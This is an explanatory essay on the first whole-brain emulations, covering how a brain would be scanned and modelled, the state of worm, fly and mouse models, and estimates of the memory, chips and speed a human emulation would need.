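# Speed, Copy Number and Security of the First Whole-Brain Emulations

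## What is a whole-brain emulation, and how far off is the first human one?

A whole-brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would, through the same internal processes. Nobody has emulated a human brain or, by the stricter definitions, even a worm's. So far, researchers have produced engineering estimates and some working models of small nervous systems, while economists, philosophers and lawyers have argued at length about what would follow if emulation worked.

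The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means. An emulation matches them "for the same internal reasons", by reproducing the causes inside the system at some chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can pick up the diarist's style and opinions and write convincing new entries. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain behind it. An emulation of the diarist would find the memory or report that there was none.

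In an interview with Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the economist Robin Hanson compared brain emulation to moving an old program onto a new computer. You can watch what the program does and write something similar, or you can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, so you don't need to understand the program at all. Emulation is attractive for brains for the same reason, since copying the parts and the rules they follow requires no theory of thought. But you still have to know those rules, and learning them is a large share of the difficulty.

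The parts are mainly neurons, the cells that carry the brain's signals. A human brain has about 86 billion of them. Most neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel to synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. The brain has well over a hundred trillion synapses. A full map of neurons and synapses is called a connectome. The simplest spiking models treat each neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and track the ion channels in its membrane. In principle a model could include single molecules, but nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs.

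Zanichelli and colleagues say that, to count as an emulation, a model must at minimum have a verified connectome, diverse cell types, neurons with compartments, connections that grow and disappear, and neuromodulators (chemical messengers, such as dopamine, that change how neurons respond). They call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, but a model could meet all these requirements and still reproduce the brain poorly.

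### Scanning, modelling, computing

An emulation needs a scan of the brain, a model built from the scan, and a computer that can run the model. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) defines the technology by these steps and includes a real or virtual body. *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2013) lists the simulated body and its surroundings as a separate requirement.

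Scanning has to distinguish single synapses, which takes a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres. The established method is to fix the brain chemically after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph each one with an electron microscope and use software to trace the neurons from section to section. A newer method, expansion microscopy, also destroys the brain. It swells the tissue in a gel until the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and it lets researchers stain particular proteins, most of which electron microscopes cannot show.

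A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, gives reasons to doubt that a living person's brain could be scanned in enough detail. Functional MRI resolves about 100 micrometres at best, which is thousands of times too coarse. Two-photon microscopes resolve one micrometre, but only in the outer millimetre of tissue, because light scatters. Any method would also have to carry petabytes of data out through living tissue without harming it. This is one analyst's plausibility argument, drafted with help from a language model, not a proof. Still, nobody has a credible way to scan a living brain in that detail, so the first person to be emulated will presumably have died first. The scan also can't be repeated, so if a protein that nobody stained for turns out to matter, no one can go back and look for it.

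A scan records the brain's structure at one moment. To turn it into a running emulation, modellers also need rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how it changes with use. The rules for what happens over milliseconds are standard biophysics, backed by decades of experiments. Over minutes and hours, synapses strengthen or weaken in lasting ways, and over days and weeks they form and disappear. An emulation would need these lasting changes, called long-term plasticity, to form new memories. They depend on gene expression, protein synthesis, hormones and sleep. Researchers cannot track them synapse by synapse through an intact brain, because microscopes with high enough resolution destroy the tissue in taking the first image.

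Most existing models therefore leave out long-term plasticity. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts that an emulation without it would behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Including plasticity but getting its rules slightly wrong might do subtler harm. The memo compares this to chronic drug use, which can leave a person recognisably similar but with altered learning, emotions and personality. Nobody has been able to test that.

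The rules also need numerical values, and the natural way to get them is to record living neurons at work. No one has simultaneously recorded even 90% of an animal's neurons individually, in any species. Such recordings are so remote a prospect in mammals that modellers hope to infer what a neuron does from its shape, connections and proteins instead. The size of a synapse does predict its strength in mouse cortex, which is some encouragement, but the general method remains unproven.

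Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second. Memory capacity is how much data the chips can hold ready for use, and an emulation must store data for every synapse. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chips can read and write those data. Zanichelli and colleagues think that memory capacity and the links between chips now limit mammal-sized models more than arithmetic does.

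An emulation is data, whatever hardware it runs on, so it can be either stored or running. A state file is the stored data that specify one emulation at one moment. An instance is one running emulation. A state file does nothing on its own, but someone with enough hardware could start one instance from it, or a hundred.

### From worm to human

The table gives the state of the raw data, from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

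| Species | Neurons | Connectome | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, about ten individuals | about 50% |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | about 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain with nerve cord | about 1% |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | 1–2% |
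| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | close to 0% |

Sceptics point out that the worm C. elegans has had a wiring diagram since 1986 and still has no convincing digital counterpart. The best attempt is BAAIWorm (2024), which models 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, each divided into small compartments. The neurons control a simulated body that crawls in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical. The model has no other behaviours and cannot learn. An optimisation procedure adjusted its synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings.

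In *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay, Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, says the worm has long been hard to emulate because of missing data: a crawling worm bends and swings its head too much for anyone to track all its neurons. That is a fair explanation, but it also means that a complete map of the worm's 300 neurons was not enough to show how they work. When researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and watched the others respond, covering 23,433 pairs, signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, because some chemical signals bypass the synapses. The plan for emulating larger brains still relies heavily on maps.

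Most of the news since 2025 concerns the fruit fly and builds on a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues. The model treats each of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons as a point and connects them according to the real connectome. When the taste neurons receive artificial sugar signals, activity spreads to the neurons that control feeding, in reasonable agreement with recordings from real flies. The model does something similar for grooming. Most of the simulated neurons were silent during these tests.

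In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu works, released a video of this brain model steering a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and eats. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quoted a co-founder describing it as the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". According to Carboncopies, a group that promotes emulation research, the chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies responded by calling for agreed success criteria.

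Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Taste and touch signals enter the right sensory neurons, and the connectome model computes the resulting brain activity. But the model controls the body through only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands down from the brain, and the team chose by hand how strongly each one affects speed or turning. Controllers trained to imitate walking flies produce the leg movements. Visual signals reach the brain model but barely affect behaviour. Plasticity, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing. The demonstration therefore reproduced a few paths from sensation to command, most of them already in the 2024 model.

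Two weeks later, The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reported on a preprint, *The digital sphinx*, in which a network based on a worm's connectome drives a virtual fly's body. The lifelike movement comes from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on biologically absurd assumptions. A reviewer for the journal eLife read the preprint as a direct rebuttal of the upload claim. Since a network based on a worm's wiring can make a virtual fly walk, such walking is weak evidence that anyone has captured a fly's brain.

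The maps keep improving. A connectome of an adult male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, set off a wave of stunts in September 2026, presented as fly brains playing Doom and other video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the ones whose code he could find. Most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and the maker of the Beat Saber demo said that it had overtrained on one track and made little use of its visual input. "We have not uploaded flies", Mineault wrote. A map published in Nature in June 2026 is more useful for emulation, because it traces how the fly's nervous system connects to the rest of its body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, local circuits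 coordinate much of the fly's behaviour, which a model of the brain alone would miss.

Larval zebrafish are the best candidates for matching neural activity to wiring because they are transparent. One project recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single fish, roughly once a second for two hours, and then imaged the same brain under an electron microscope. Schons expected the finished connectome in 2026. Existing fish models are narrower in scope. For example, simZFish reproduces the reflex that keeps a fish in place in a current well enough to steer a swimming robot, but represents whole groups of neurons by their average firing rates.

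Researchers have modelled parts of the mouse brain. The largest model that the Allen Institute, a research non-profit in Seattle, mentioned in a May 2026 survey has 230,000 neurons of visual cortex. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on about 14,000 graphics chips, taking ten hours to produce five minutes of activity. Its speed factor, subjective or brain time divided by clock time, was 1/120. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its members and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The output correlated moderately with the man's own brain scans. The run was a useful test of hardware, but it was a simulation in the sense above, because the team had no access to the causes inside his head.

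### The estimate for a human brain

Schons projects the first human emulation by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and calls this projection optimistic. He says the date could be off by 20 to 50 years and the cost easily by a factor of ten. If the date slips by that much, the first emulation would arrive between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

The projection depends on success in a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, which Schons thinks possible in three to eight years for about $100 million. A mouse would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion. He assumes that software will take over nearly all the checking of traced neurons, which looks likely, since a recent Google tool already cuts the human labour about eightyfold. He also assumes that function can be inferred from structure, which he calls speculative. The budget is tight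 even on his own figures, since a simple extrapolation from the mouse gives about $100 billion for the first human connectome alone.

Schons also expects to pool data from many individuals, so his first human emulation would be generic, with nobody's memories or personality. It would not meet the definition above, which requires emulating a particular brain, and he gives no date for an emulation that would.

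Other forecasts add little independent support. The Allen Institute also puts human emulation a few decades away, but it was summarising the 2025 report, which one of its scientists co-wrote. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts expert timelines at the mid-2040s at the earliest, though these generally refer to running a brain for a few seconds. Its author expects human-level AI well before then, but estimates that emulation would still take at least a year of further work even with superintelligent assistance, because tissue takes weeks to prepare and someone has to try the method on mice first. Schons is also sceptical that AI will speed up the whole pipeline, for much the same reason. Both could be underrating how much very capable AI would help with modelling, where the obstacles are less physical.

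"Early" emulations are those that run in the first years after a human emulation works, whenever that is. Every claim about their speed, number, price or legal standing is conditional on that success. Most of these claims also assume that the emulation copies a particular person and can learn and remember, which is more than the late-2040s estimate covers.

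## How much computing power and memory would one emulation need?

The computing power and memory needed depend mainly on the level of detail, and nobody knows what level an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, therefore considered eleven levels, from large brain modules down to quantum states. For most levels, they multiplied the number of parts a program would have to track by the bytes needed to store each part, which gave the memory, and by the operations needed to keep it up to date, which gave the computing power. They also estimated when $1 million would buy enough hardware to run the brain in real time. The table shows five of their levels, with processing dates based on the price of ordinary computers.

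| Level of detail | What the program tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Processing (FLOP/s) | $1 million buys the memory | $1 million buys the processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections between groups | 50 | 10¹⁵ | by 2008 | 2023 |
| Spiking network | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments, 10 variables each | 10,000 | 10²² | 2019 | 2068 |
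| Metabolome | 10¹⁶ compartments, 100 chemicals each | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2029 | 2087 |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 3×10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2069 | 2201 |

They called these order-of-magnitude estimates "quite debatable", but thought precision hardly mattered while computers were improving so fast. A tenfold error would shift a predicted date by only about five years.

An electrophysiological model needs ten thousand times as much processing as a spiking network model, but hardly any more memory. A variable takes up one byte however often it changes, but the processor has to update each compartment 10,000 times a second, using about a thousand operations each time. According to these dates, $1 million could have bought enough memory to store an electrophysiological model in 2019, but won't buy enough processing power to run one in real time until 2068.

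Sandberg and Bostrom also gave a faster timeline based on supercomputers, in which the processing and memory for a spiking network both arrive in 2019. The shared date looks like a mistake, because the supercomputer dates start from Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million, while the column heading gives a budget of $1 million. By their price formula, $1 million would buy the processing in 2026, seven years after the memory. The inputs in the same row also multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten times the printed total, and correcting that would add nearly four more years.

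Later work can repeat mistakes like these. One entry in the 2008 appendix puts the storage for a compartment model at 1.12×10²⁸ bits, but its inputs multiply to 1.12×10¹⁷. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the larger number as the top of the range for storage.

The price forecast for memory was also too optimistic. El Capitan, an American supercomputer completed in 2024, has 5.4 petabytes (5,400 terabytes) of fast memory, and Zanichelli and colleagues give about $600 million as the typical cost of such machines. By the 2008 trend, $1 million should have bought 8 petabytes in 2019. This comparison overstates the forecast's error, since a supercomputer's price covers much besides memory and its memory is a faster, more expensive kind.

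### A worked estimate

Zanichelli and colleagues work through two scenarios. The simpler one uses point neurons, while the one they call moderately complex gives each neuron five compartments. Each compartment follows the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how ion channels open and close as the voltage changes. The synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which a synapse uses up some of its resources each time it transmits and needs time to recover.

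This richer scenario is the usual starting point for hardware estimates. It still leaves out long-term plasticity, neuromodulators and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

The program advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so it takes 10,000 steps to simulate one second. At each step a neuron costs 345 operations and a synapse costs 8. For a whole human brain running in real time, that gives:

- Neurons: 86 billion × 3.45×10⁶ FLOP/s = 3.0×10¹⁷ FLOP/s
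- Synapses: 170 trillion × 8×10⁴ FLOP/s = 1.36×10¹⁹ FLOP/s
- Total: about 1.4×10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Simulating a neuron takes about 43 times as much computation as simulating a synapse, but there are some 2,000 synapses for every neuron, so synapses account for 98% of the computation. They take up an even larger share of the memory. At 16 bytes each, they need 2.7 petabytes in total, while the neurons need only about 7 terabytes.

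Zanichelli and colleagues chart their totals and keep the inputs in public data files. The requirements per neuron and per synapse given here come from those files, as cited row by row in the 2026 memo on emulation and AI. The memo's author used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, for the calculations and says that Claude wrote most of the appendices. Nearly all of the hardware accounting is in those appendices, so it needs checking.

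The inputs look sound. The neuron figure is 690 operations per compartment per millisecond, which falls within the range Zanichelli and colleagues give for Hodgkin–Huxley models, from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Eight operations per step is about right for a simple update of a synapse with three variables.

The 16 bytes per synapse are a tighter allowance, made up of three 4-byte variables and a 4-byte address for the receiving neuron. The address can distinguish only 4.3 billion neurons, which is enough if neurons are numbered separately on each chip. But the 16 bytes include no separate place for the synapse's lasting strength, which any emulation of a particular person has to record. Storing it in another four bytes per synapse would add 0.7 petabytes.

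A count of operations is also a poor guide to how efficiently a real machine will perform them. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2006 simulation by Djurfeldt and colleagues that resembles the moderate scenario on a small scale, with 22 million six-compartment neurons and 11 billion synapses of three variables each. It ran on an IBM supercomputer with a nominal capacity of 11.5×10¹² FLOP/s and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second. At its nominal capacity, the machine could have done about 70 times as many operations in that time as the estimates above imply were needed. Software has improved since 2006, but a brain model is still unlikely to use anything close to a chip's full capacity.

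These figures cover only running the brain model. Zanichelli and colleagues do not estimate the computing power needed to fit the model to data beforehand, because it varies too much with the method. Simulating a body and surroundings would add little. Sandberg and Bostrom put a detailed body at around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a convincing environment at several times that, well under 1% of what the neurons alone require.

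### From operations to chips

The H100, a chip with 80 gigabytes of fast memory that Nvidia sells for AI work, is a convenient unit for these estimates. Its peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so 14,000 of them would seem to be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the human brain in this way with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s belonging to the AI company xAI, and conclude that such a machine could run the moderate scenario.

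The comparison is too generous to the H100, which reaches its peak speed only with its tensor cores, circuits that multiply large, dense grids of numbers. Language models consist mostly of such multiplications, but a brain emulation would not, because each neuron connects to only a few thousand of the other 86 billion. The memo therefore counts only the chip's general-purpose circuits, which manage 6.7×10¹³ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. At that speed, the moderate scenario needs 209,000 chips.

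Even those chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so reading all 80 gigabytes takes 27 milliseconds. If the memory is full of synapses, the chip can go through them about 37 times a second, but the simulation needs 10,000 passes a second. The only remedy is to use more chips, about nine million, and leave each one's memory almost empty. The memo assumes that some reuse of data would bring this down to between 400,000 and a million, but it gives no calculation for the reduction, and it's hard to see what the chips would reuse when each synapse comes up once per step.

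Most of this computation is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times a second, so in more than 99.9% of the steps no signal reaches a given synapse, and its variables decay along a known curve. An event-driven simulation waits until a spike arrives to update the synapse, then calculates the variables' current values from the equation for the curve. This takes roughly 100 operations, so at one spike a second, a synapse needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000.

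Event-driven simulation doesn't reduce the computation needed for neurons, because their voltages change continuously and the program still has to step through them. Given the computing requirements above, the total saving for a human brain is therefore at most a factor of about 47, even if the synapses needed no computation. This is less than the several orders of magnitude that Zanichelli and colleagues write it would save even in the moderate scenario.

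In practice the saving would be smaller, because graphics chips are slow at fetching synapses scattered across their memory and spikes between chips must travel over a network. The memo estimates a factor of 10 to 50, with 25 as the central guess, but reports finding no benchmark of event-driven simulation on anything like this many chips. The saving also depends on how often neurons fire. With the memo's penalties for scattered memory and network traffic, it falls from a factor of about 30 at one spike per second to about 18 at three.

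Zanichelli and colleagues add that the bookkeeping can cancel the savings in densely connected networks with high firing rates, and that few of the programs researchers use on graphics chips support event-driven simulation well. The method is sound, but how much it would save at this scale is a guess.

An emulation that can learn needs more memory. The memo's author allows another 16 bytes per synapse for long-term plasticity, to hold traces of recent activity, the local calcium level and markers for changes that should last. That doubles the memory to 5.4 petabytes, and the author doubles the arithmetic as well. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 reduces the memory to about 3.5 petabytes. If the plasticity variables have to stay at 32 bits, so that rounding doesn't erase tiny changes, the total is 4.4 petabytes. The 16 bytes are a placeholder, since nobody knows the rules of long-term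 plasticity in the brain.

The table compares the memo's results at this stage with those calculated from its own inputs. All figures are for an emulation that runs in real time and keeps all its synapses.

| What limits the machine | Memo's figure (H100-equivalents) | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Memory capacity | 40,000 | 44,000 to 55,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | no longer a limit | 12,000 to 36,000 at one spike a second |

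The arithmetic figure is too low because the memo counts the benefit of 16-bit numbers twice, once by halving the work and again by doubling the chip's speed. The error doesn't matter much, since memory requires far more chips than arithmetic does.

The bandwidth figure matters more. When a spike arrives, the chip reads the synapse's record and writes it back, which moves about 64 bytes. At one spike a second, emulating the whole brain moves 11 petabytes a second. By the memo's estimate, scattered reading and writing gets only 10 to 30% of a chip's full bandwidth, so the emulation needs 12,000 to 36,000 chips. At three spikes a second it needs three times as many, and bandwidth may then be a tighter limit than capacity.

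Learning could make this worse. In some models, calcium at each synapse drives the lasting changes, and the memo's author suggests updating it 100 times a second. Reading and writing a single 4-byte value that often for every synapse would use the full bandwidth of about 45,000 H100s. The memo counts only the arithmetic for these updates, not the memory traffic. The problem goes away if the program can also wait until a spike arrives to update calcium, but whether it can depends on which model is right.

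### Why memory sets the size

The memo's main estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents for one emulation, with 20,000 in the middle. Only the top of that range is for an emulation with all its synapses. The lower figures are correct only if the program can discard a large share of them.

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulation to be limited more by processing than by memory, because it would probably have to update most of its variables at every step. Event-driven simulation removes the need for most of those updates and cuts the arithmetic by a factor of ten or more, but it still has to keep inactive synapses in memory that the chip can reach quickly.

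Manufacturers have also improved processing speed much faster than memory. In 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator had 41×10¹² FLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory. Twenty years later, El Capitan has about 42,000 times the processing speed but only 540 times the memory. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, processing speed grows about 240-fold at these rates, memory bandwidth about 10-fold and link bandwidth about 5-fold.

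If the trend holds, counting in H100-equivalents will become misleading. Analysts usually convert newer chips into H100s by arithmetic speed, but a future chip that counts as ten H100s may hold far fewer than ten times as many synapses as one H100.

An existing supercomputer, El Capitan, has 5.4 petabytes of memory, which would hold one emulation of the moderate kind with plasticity. Its nominal processing speed is also sufficient, but it is much less certain that it could move the spikes between its chips in time.

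Past simulations offer a rough check on the bytes per synapse. In 2007 Frye and colleagues ran 8 million simple neurons, with synapses that could learn by a basic rule, at a tenth of real-time speed. Their machine had about 21 bytes of memory per synapse, the same as the memo's 3.5 petabytes would provide. The 2024 Fudan simulation used 14,012 chips with 16 gigabytes each, or about 4 bytes for each of the model's roughly 50 trillion synapses, which is too little even for the moderate scenario without learning.

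In 2005 Izhikevich simulated a network of 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors. He avoided storing the synapses by generating the random connections again each time the program used them. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. An emulation can't use this method because a particular person's connections can't be generated from a formula.

Hardware built for spiking networks has the same shortage. Intel's Hala Point, a research system of this kind, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. A human brain's neurons would fill 75 of these systems, and its synapses would fill about 1,300.

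### Throwing away weak synapses

Since memory sets the size of an emulation, the most direct way to shrink one is to store fewer synapses. Synaptic strengths are very uneven, with a few strong connections and many weak ones. The memo suggests that deleting the weakest 50 to 90% might reduce the memory two- to tenfold. Storing 2 petabytes would take 25,000 chips and 1 petabyte would take 12,500, which the memo rounds down to 20,000 and 10,000.

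Nobody has tested deleting weak synapses on a detailed brain model, as the author acknowledges. It might work over a few seconds if the emulation's synapses are fixed. It is riskier for an emulation that learns, because learning strengthens weak synapses, and the program would have deleted the ones that new memories need. Thousands of weak inputs can also add up to a strong one. A cautious team would keep every synapse in the first emulation and delete weak ones from a copy to see what changed. For that first emulation, 44,000 to 55,000 H100-equivalents is therefore a better estimate than the memo's 20,000.

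### Compressing the emulation

Some estimates of the brain's computing power are far lower than anything above. Carlsmith's central estimate, from 2020, is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the peak speed of a single H100. Moravec got 10¹⁴ operations a second by estimating the computing needed to match the retina's image processing and scaling up to the whole brain.

These estimates are for matching the brain's abilities, which a program could do without emulating a particular person. Ray Kurzweil made much the same distinction in 2005, according to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022). He estimated that simulating all the neural components would take 10¹⁹ calculations a second, close to the moderate scenario, but that 10¹⁶ would be enough to match what each brain region does.

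Reaching such figures for an emulation of a particular person would require compressing it. The usual method, distillation, is to train a smaller neural network to imitate the original model. If the brain divides neatly into regions, each region's spikes provide plenty of training data, and the memo's author thinks that imitating a few seconds of behaviour might be computationally feasible. If the network can learn only from what the emulation says and does, it gets far less information. To learn how someone's beliefs and habits change over years, it might need years of the emulation's experience as training data.

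It's unclear how much compression is possible in principle. Landauer estimated in 1986, from memory experiments, that people retain about two bits per second of waking life, or roughly 200 megabytes over a lifetime, which is a tiny fraction of several petabytes. But the estimate covers only what memory tests can measure, which leaves out most of a person's individual skills and temperament.

Relying on compression has two further problems. A network trained only on outputs is a simulation, and could produce false memories as the diary-trained model would. Distillation also requires a working emulation to train on, so it might greatly reduce the computing power and memory that later emulations need, but the first must run at full size, except for any components researchers have already compressed.

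### A coarser or finer model

Perhaps the moderate scenario is more detailed than necessary. A point neuron needs only 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, and Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10 operations for each synaptic update in a spiking network. If synapses update only when a spike arrives and each neuron fires once a second, a human brain would need 2 to 5×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's figure. Memory would fall much less, because at the 8 bytes per connection that Sandberg and Bostrom allow, 170 trillion synapses still take 1.4 petabytes, the memory of about 17,000 H100s. A much simpler neuron model would therefore greatly reduce the arithmetic but cut the number of chips by only about two thirds.

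Modeling neurons in more detail increases the arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues note that realistic neurons might need hundreds of compartments instead of five. Event-driven simulation can't skip the extra compartments, so the arithmetic grows in proportion to their number. At about 100 compartments per neuron, arithmetic overtakes memory as the main limit. At 500, it requires about 230,000 H100-equivalents, before any allowance for inefficiency. The number of compartments explains most of the gap between the moderate scenario and the 2008 electrophysiology level, for which Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10,000 per neuron.

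If an emulation has to track the chemistry inside cells, no foreseeable collection of today's chips could run it. Emulation at the metabolome level would need 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or about 77 billion H100s working at full speed with 16-bit numbers. Simulating individual atoms is further off still, since even specialised machines cover only microseconds of activity in very small systems. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such simulations to help instead by supplying measurements for simpler models. That works only if a few numbers per synapse can sum up the chemistry, and nobody has shown that they can for long-term plasticity.

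## How fast could the first emulations run?

An emulation with a speed factor of 1 runs in real time, and one with a speed factor of 5 simulates five hours of brain activity in one hour. Papers on brain simulation usually give the inverse. *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices* (2023), for example, defines a "real-time factor" as computing time divided by simulated time, so a real-time factor of 65 means 65 times slower than real time.

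The hardware estimates above imply a speed factor of roughly 1 to 5 on a machine just large enough to hold one emulation, assuming efficient software and neurons that fire about once a second. The largest brain simulations so far have run much more slowly.

### The time available for each step

If each step simulates 100 microseconds of brain activity, the program has to compute it within 100 microseconds to run in real time, or within 100/N microseconds to run at N times that speed. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so extra hardware can't compute later steps in advance and can only reduce the time each step takes to compute.

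The 2026 memo's middle estimate for one emulation is a fleet of 20,000 H100s. Each chip holds 4.3 million neurons and, at 345 operations per neuron, must do about 1.5 billion operations per step. With 16-bit numbers that takes 11 microseconds, which caps the speed factor at about 9 even if synapses and communication take no time. With 32-bit numbers the cap is half as high. The memo puts the maximum at about 5. At that speed a step lasts 20 microseconds, and the 11 spent on neurons leave 9 for everything else.

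Nine microseconds is probably too short for each step's data transfer. If neurons spike once a second, signals reach about 17 billion synapses in each step. Fitting the brain onto 20,000 chips means deleting roughly 40% of the synapses, but each chip still has to move about 31 megabytes per step at 64 bytes per update. At 10 to 30% of full bandwidth, the memo's allowance for scattered access, the transfer takes 35 to 100 microseconds. The speed factor is then at most about 1 to 3.

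An emulation that keeps all its synapses needs 44,000 to 55,000 chips, and the extra chips add bandwidth as well as memory. This fleet could reach a speed factor between 1.2 and 4.6 at one spike a second, or between 0.4 and 1.5 at three spikes a second. If each neuron had 100 compartments instead of five, the neuron arithmetic alone would limit the fleet to about real time.

### Do all the chips have to wait for each other?

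If all the chips synchronise before each new step, as the memo's author assumes, network delays become a serious obstacle at high speeds. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026) reports that a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop on LineShine, a new Chinese supercomputer. That is longer than the whole step at a speed factor of 100, which lasts one microsecond.

But spikes in a brain also take time to travel along a nerve fibre and cross a synapse, so a chip can safely keep computing without input from other chips until the earliest moment at which one of their spikes could affect its neurons. NEST, a widely used simulator, exchanges spikes at intervals set by the shortest delay in the network. If the shortest delay between chips were one millisecond, they would need to exchange spikes only once every ten steps. At a speed factor of 5, they would have 200 microseconds for each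 exchange instead of 20.

In the human-scale model that Feng and colleagues ran on LineShine, delays average 75.7 steps, but the shortest is a single step, so the machine can't skip exchanges. Their program sends the urgent spikes first and uses spare capacity to send later ones ahead of time. This made the whole simulation 59 to 262% faster than it was with standard methods of group communication, partly because processors no longer had to sort through spikes meant for other processors.

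The shortest delays are mostly between neighbouring neurons, which can share a chip. But the program has to divide the tissue between chips somewhere, so some neighbouring neurons will end up on different chips. Some neighbouring neurons also have gap junctions, direct electrical connections with practically no delay.

Exchanging spikes less often also reduces the time chips spend waiting for each other. Brain regions differ in how much they fire, and *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) notes that the slowest chip determines how long the whole simulation takes. If the chips synchronize only every ten steps, short bursts of activity have time to even out.

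So the memo's assumption is too strict, but relaxing it doesn't raise the limits above, because each chip still has to simulate all its own neurons and synapses. Relaxing it matters more for a much larger machine built for speed.

### How fast have the largest simulations run?

The usual reference point is the Fudan simulation of a human brain, which ran at about 1/120 of real time. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports that simulating one second of brain time took 65 seconds at an average of 7 spikes per neuron per second, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30. The 1/120 figure therefore describes the slowest of the three cases, with a firing rate well above what most cortical neurons sustain.

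The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo and the Allen Institute announced a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has far fewer neurons, but models ion flow and voltage in many compartments of each. According to GeekWire, simulating one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller-scale simulation of patches from 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex.

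| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Times slower than life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Points | 14,012 graphics chips | 65 to 119 |
| Human brain, Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Points | 18,432 nodes with 11.2 million cores | Not reported |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 145,728 nodes | Up to 32 |
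| Macaque visual cortex, Golosio and colleagues | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | Points | 32 graphics chips | About 15 |

The speed factor of the newest human-scale run, from September 2026, is unknown because Feng and colleagues report about 2,900 seconds of computing but not how much brain time the run simulated. Neither human-scale model can learn.

The Fudan simulation was further from real-time emulation than its speed suggests. Lu and colleagues used steps of one millisecond, and even their fastest run took 65 milliseconds to compute each step. A real-time emulation with 0.1-millisecond steps would have to finish each step 650 times faster, with more complex neurons and several times as many synapses. Their simulation also left out signal delays, and Golosio and colleagues say it did not store information about individual synapses, which an emulation would need to store.

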